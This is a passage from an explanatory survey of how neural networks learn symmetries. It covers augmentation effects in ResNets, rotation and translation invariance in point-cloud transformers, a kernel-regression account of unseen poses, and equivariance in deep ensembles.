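Bruintjes and colleagues trained ResNet-44, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), using three random seeds for each. They measured the network's response to diagonal shifts of 1 to 16 pixels. Random cropping, which shifts the picture, and RandAugment, which applies a mixture of random alterations, both raised equivariance to translation from the middle layers onwards. Horizontal flips had no clear effect, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, lowered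 the score slightly in the middle layers. The equivariance and invariance scores were the same in every case, so the network was not storing different positions in different channels. These results are direct evidence that augmentation changes the hidden layers, whereas the similarity scores (CKA) that rose after training with rotated data came from final layers. Because the experiment measured responses to shifts, it doesn't show that augmentation creates families of rotated or mirrored detectors.

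Bruintjes and colleagues trained a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10 with its original number of channels per layer, and with two, four and eight times as many. The wider networks were less equivariant to translation in their intermediate layers, although all of them ended up equally invariant. The bias in the score can't explain this, because more channels mean more chances of a good match, which would raise the scores of wider networks. The researchers suggest that a small network has to compress what it represents, and that equivariant features are an efficient way to do so.

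That explanation may not apply to rotated families. Convolution applies a detector at every position using a single channel, but ten curve detectors at different orientations take up ten channels, so a narrow network may have less room for them. The wider networks here were less equivariant only in their hidden layers, so the effect of width does not necessarily contradict the finding from Lie derivatives that larger models are more equivariant, which concerns outputs.

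The ranking of the six ImageNet networks by rotation equivariance almost reversed between the hidden layers and the outputs. In the early and middle layers, the vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer were less equivariant to both translation and rotation than the convolutional networks. After the final pooling step, the vision transformer was the most equivariant to rotation of all six, while ResNeXt-101 and Inception-v3, which had the highest rotation scores in their hidden layers, had the lowest.

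### Transformers that read points

A transformer may become invariant without any rotated copies of features. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, examined this in small transformers with two blocks and one attention head per block. The inputs were point clouds rather than images, so the network received each object as the coordinates of a set of points in space.

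One study trained classifiers on randomly transformed copies of each object and varied the number of copies. It used two datasets: one had five artificial classes that differ in topology, such as the number of holes, and the other, ModelNet10, had ten kinds of everyday object. The study measured accuracy on newly transformed objects and how much the predicted probabilities changed under the transformation.

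| Transformations | How well the transformer learned to ignore them |
|---|---|
| Translation or change of scale alone | Well, from few transformed copies |
| Rotation alone, with or without reflection | Well, but ModelNet10 needed more copies |
| Rotation and translation together, with or without scaling | Less easily on ModelNet10 |
| Stretching, shearing and other maps that change angles | Worst, even with many copies |

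The learned invariance also held for larger rotations, shifts and changes of scale than those used in training. Shifts changed the transformer's predictions less than those of PointNet, a network designed for point clouds.

For rotation, the explanation lies in the attention scores, which determine how much each point draws on every other point. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors for two points, the score is

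sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ B xⱼ / √d,

where d is the length of the vectors and B is a matrix of learned weights. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the dot product of the two vectors. A rotation R changes both vectors but preserves their lengths and the angle between them, so the score stays the same.

The learned B doesn't have to be this simple. The network converts each point's scores into weights that add up to 1, and this step ignores any constant added to all of them. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of 5, 4 and 3. Only the differences between scores need to survive the rotation. If rotation turns each row vector x into xR, the exact condition is

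xᵢᵀ (R B Rᵀ − B)(xⱼ − xₖ) = 0

for all points i, j and k. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained a transformer with 16 rotated copies per object and compared its attention weights for new objects at different angles. They were nearly the same at every angle, as this account predicts.

Translation invariance arises in the first block, where attention concentrates on a single point and the network tends to subtract that point's vector from the others. This leaves each point's position relative to a landmark, which doesn't change when the whole object moves. The subtraction relies on the residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output. Without this connection, training a simpler version of the network no longer produced a model that was both accurate and invariant. Scale invariance comes mainly from a step that normalises each vector, after which the attention output outweighs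 the part of the signal that still depends on size.

The same stable attention can support equivariant outputs. When a network predicts the direction a surface faces at each point, the correct answer rotates with the object. If the attention weights stay fixed while the vectors they combine rotate, the weighted sum rotates too. Measurements on a trained network were consistent with both conditions, at least for objects like those in the data.

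This evidence concerns hidden computations, but it describes relations between points, not a family of detectors tuned to different angles. The researchers also didn't intervene in the full trained transformers to test whether these mechanisms cause the invariance. The account may not extend to images either. Rotating a point cloud applies one linear map to every input vector, but rotating a photograph moves content between patches and rearranges the pixels inside each patch, so dot products between patches aren't necessarily preserved.

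### One digit without its upright pose

The point-cloud experiments included transformed versions of every class. Learning a symmetry from some classes and applying it to another is harder for a network. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, compare this to a child who has seen toys from every side but heavy furniture from only a few.

Researchers rotated handwritten digits to evenly spaced angles and trained networks on every pose except one digit's upright pose, which they saved for testing. With eight angles, a perceptron, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did much worse on the missing pose than on ordinary test images. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help. Accuracy on the missing pose improved gradually as the angles got closer together.

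Perin and Deny explain this with the theory of infinitely wide networks. Under certain assumptions, training such a network is equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts a label by combining the training labels according to how similar the inputs are. The architecture fixes the measure of similarity, called the kernel, before training starts.

In the simplest case, two objects from different classes each appear in N poses. The 2N images form a ring that alternates between the classes, which are labeled +1 and −1. If the similarity between two images depends only on their distance around the ring, the matrix K of similarities is circulant, like the sorted weight matrix of the curve circuit. Its eigenvectors are waves of different frequencies around the ring, with eigenvalues λ. The alternating labels y are the highest-frequency wave, with eigenvalue λ_N.

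When kernel regression predicts a left-out label yᵢ, its error is the i-th entry of K⁻¹y divided by the i-th diagonal entry of K⁻¹. Since y belongs to λ_N, K⁻¹y is y/λ_N. Each diagonal entry of K⁻¹ is the average of 1/λ over all frequencies. The size of the error is therefore

ε = (1/λ_N) / average(1/λ),

and the prediction is 1 − ε times the correct label. An error above 1 puts the image in the wrong class.

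With two poses per class, there are only four images, few enough to work out the formula by hand. The similarities below are invented, and each image has a similarity of 1 with itself.

| Similarity of two poses of one object | Similarity between the objects | Error ε | Prediction for a label of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.73 | −0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

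The prediction is right only when the missing image is sufficiently more similar to the other pose of the same object than to the other object. Similarities of 0.5 and 0.45, respectively, still give an error of 1.10, because the training set contains two images of the other object and only one of this object. Perin and Deny accordingly find that success requires well-separated classes and closely spaced poses. The network infers the missing image's label from neighbouring poses and doesn't learn from the complete class that rotation preserves the label.

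A convolutional network that averages each feature map over all positions has shift symmetry built in. It gives the same output for every shifted version of an image (ignoring borders), so some eigenvalues are zero and the error vanishes. A network that follows the convolution with a fully connected layer instead lacks this guarantee and generalises poorly even to shifts missing from the training data.

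The theory makes strong simplifications. Real digits don't form an evenly spaced ring, so Perin and Deny average the table of similarities to make it circulant. To cover several examples per class, they average over pairs of images. The predictions still matched the trained perceptron's accuracy qualitatively. The theory also assumes that the kernel stays fixed throughout training, which is a larger problem for explaining feature families. A network described by a fixed kernel doesn't develop new detectors, so the theory can't explain how curve detectors form. Perin and Deny cite evidence that the kernels of real networks change quickly in the first few epochs.

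Perin and Deny's conclusion that conventional networks lack a mechanism for learning symmetries they were not given applies best to the classification of unseen poses. It is compatible with the transfer of mirror-symmetric tuning from digits to faces, because that tuning depends on local features, which different categories can share, followed by pooling over positions. In their experiments, only a convolutional network with average pooling did remarkably well on missing rotations, though not perfectly. They speculate that it exploits local similarities between rotated images. Networks may thus transfer a symmetry through shared local features even if they never learn it as a general rule.

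### Averages over many networks

Randomness in training can produce a different kind of symmetry. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) study ensembles, which average the predictions of many networks that have the same design but different random starting weights. If every network trains on all the transformed versions of the data, the average prediction is equivariant even when the individual networks are not.

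As Bökman and Kahl argue, if neither the initial weights nor the data favor left or right, training is equally likely to produce a network or its mirror image, which gives each picture the score the original gives the flipped picture. Suppose one network gives a left-facing dog a score of 0.9 and a right-facing dog 0.5. Its mirror image gives them 0.5 and 0.9, so the two networks' average score is 0.7 for both dogs.

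Gerken and Kessel prove that the average prediction of infinitely wide networks, taken over all possible starting weights, is equivariant if the networks are trained with a squared-error loss and complete augmentation over a finite group. This holds at every stage of training and for every input, including images unlike the training data. Real ensembles are only approximately equivariant. In one experiment, networks predicted the energy of a small grid of magnetic spins. Rotating unfamiliar inputs changed the predictions of large ensembles of wide networks by about 0.8% of a typical energy, compared with 82% for individual networks.

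They also trained convolutional networks on rotated pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits. The table shows how many rotated versions of a digit, counting the original as one, the networks put in the same class as the original.

| Method | 4 rotations | 8 rotations | 16 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, one network | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
| Augmentation, average of 100 networks | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
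| Rotation equivariance built in | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |

The built-in method falls short at 8 and 16 rotations because of interpolation between pixels. At those finer angles, the ensemble is as consistent as the built-in method and clearly more consistent than the single network.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2024) shows that ensembles can learn equivariance without infinite width. The proof also covers continuous groups, such as all rotations, and ordinary training on small, randomly transformed batches. It requires initial weights with no preferred direction, which the usual Gaussian distribution can provide, and an architecture that allows the transformed version of every permitted filter. Square filters meet this second condition for quarter turns, but a filter whose shape changes when it turns does not, because some of its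 rotated weights would fall where the architecture allows none. The theorem concerns the exact ensemble average, and the proof doesn't establish how close a finite ensemble comes to it.

These results concern outputs, and the individual networks can be arbitrarily asymmetric. But Nordenfors and Flinth's argument relies on the fact that, at every stage of training, a set of weights and its transformed version are equally likely. To conclude from this that a single network is nearly symmetric, Bökman and Kahl had to assume that separately trained networks differ mainly in the order of their neurons.

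Without that assumption, one network could lack curve detectors at the top of the circle and another at the side, and the average over many networks would still be symmetric. To investigate the gaps in InceptionV1's curve detectors, one could train several copies of the network from different random weights and record where the gaps fall. Chance would be the likely cause if the gaps moved from copy to copy, while the photographs or the architecture would be more likely if they stayed in the same place.
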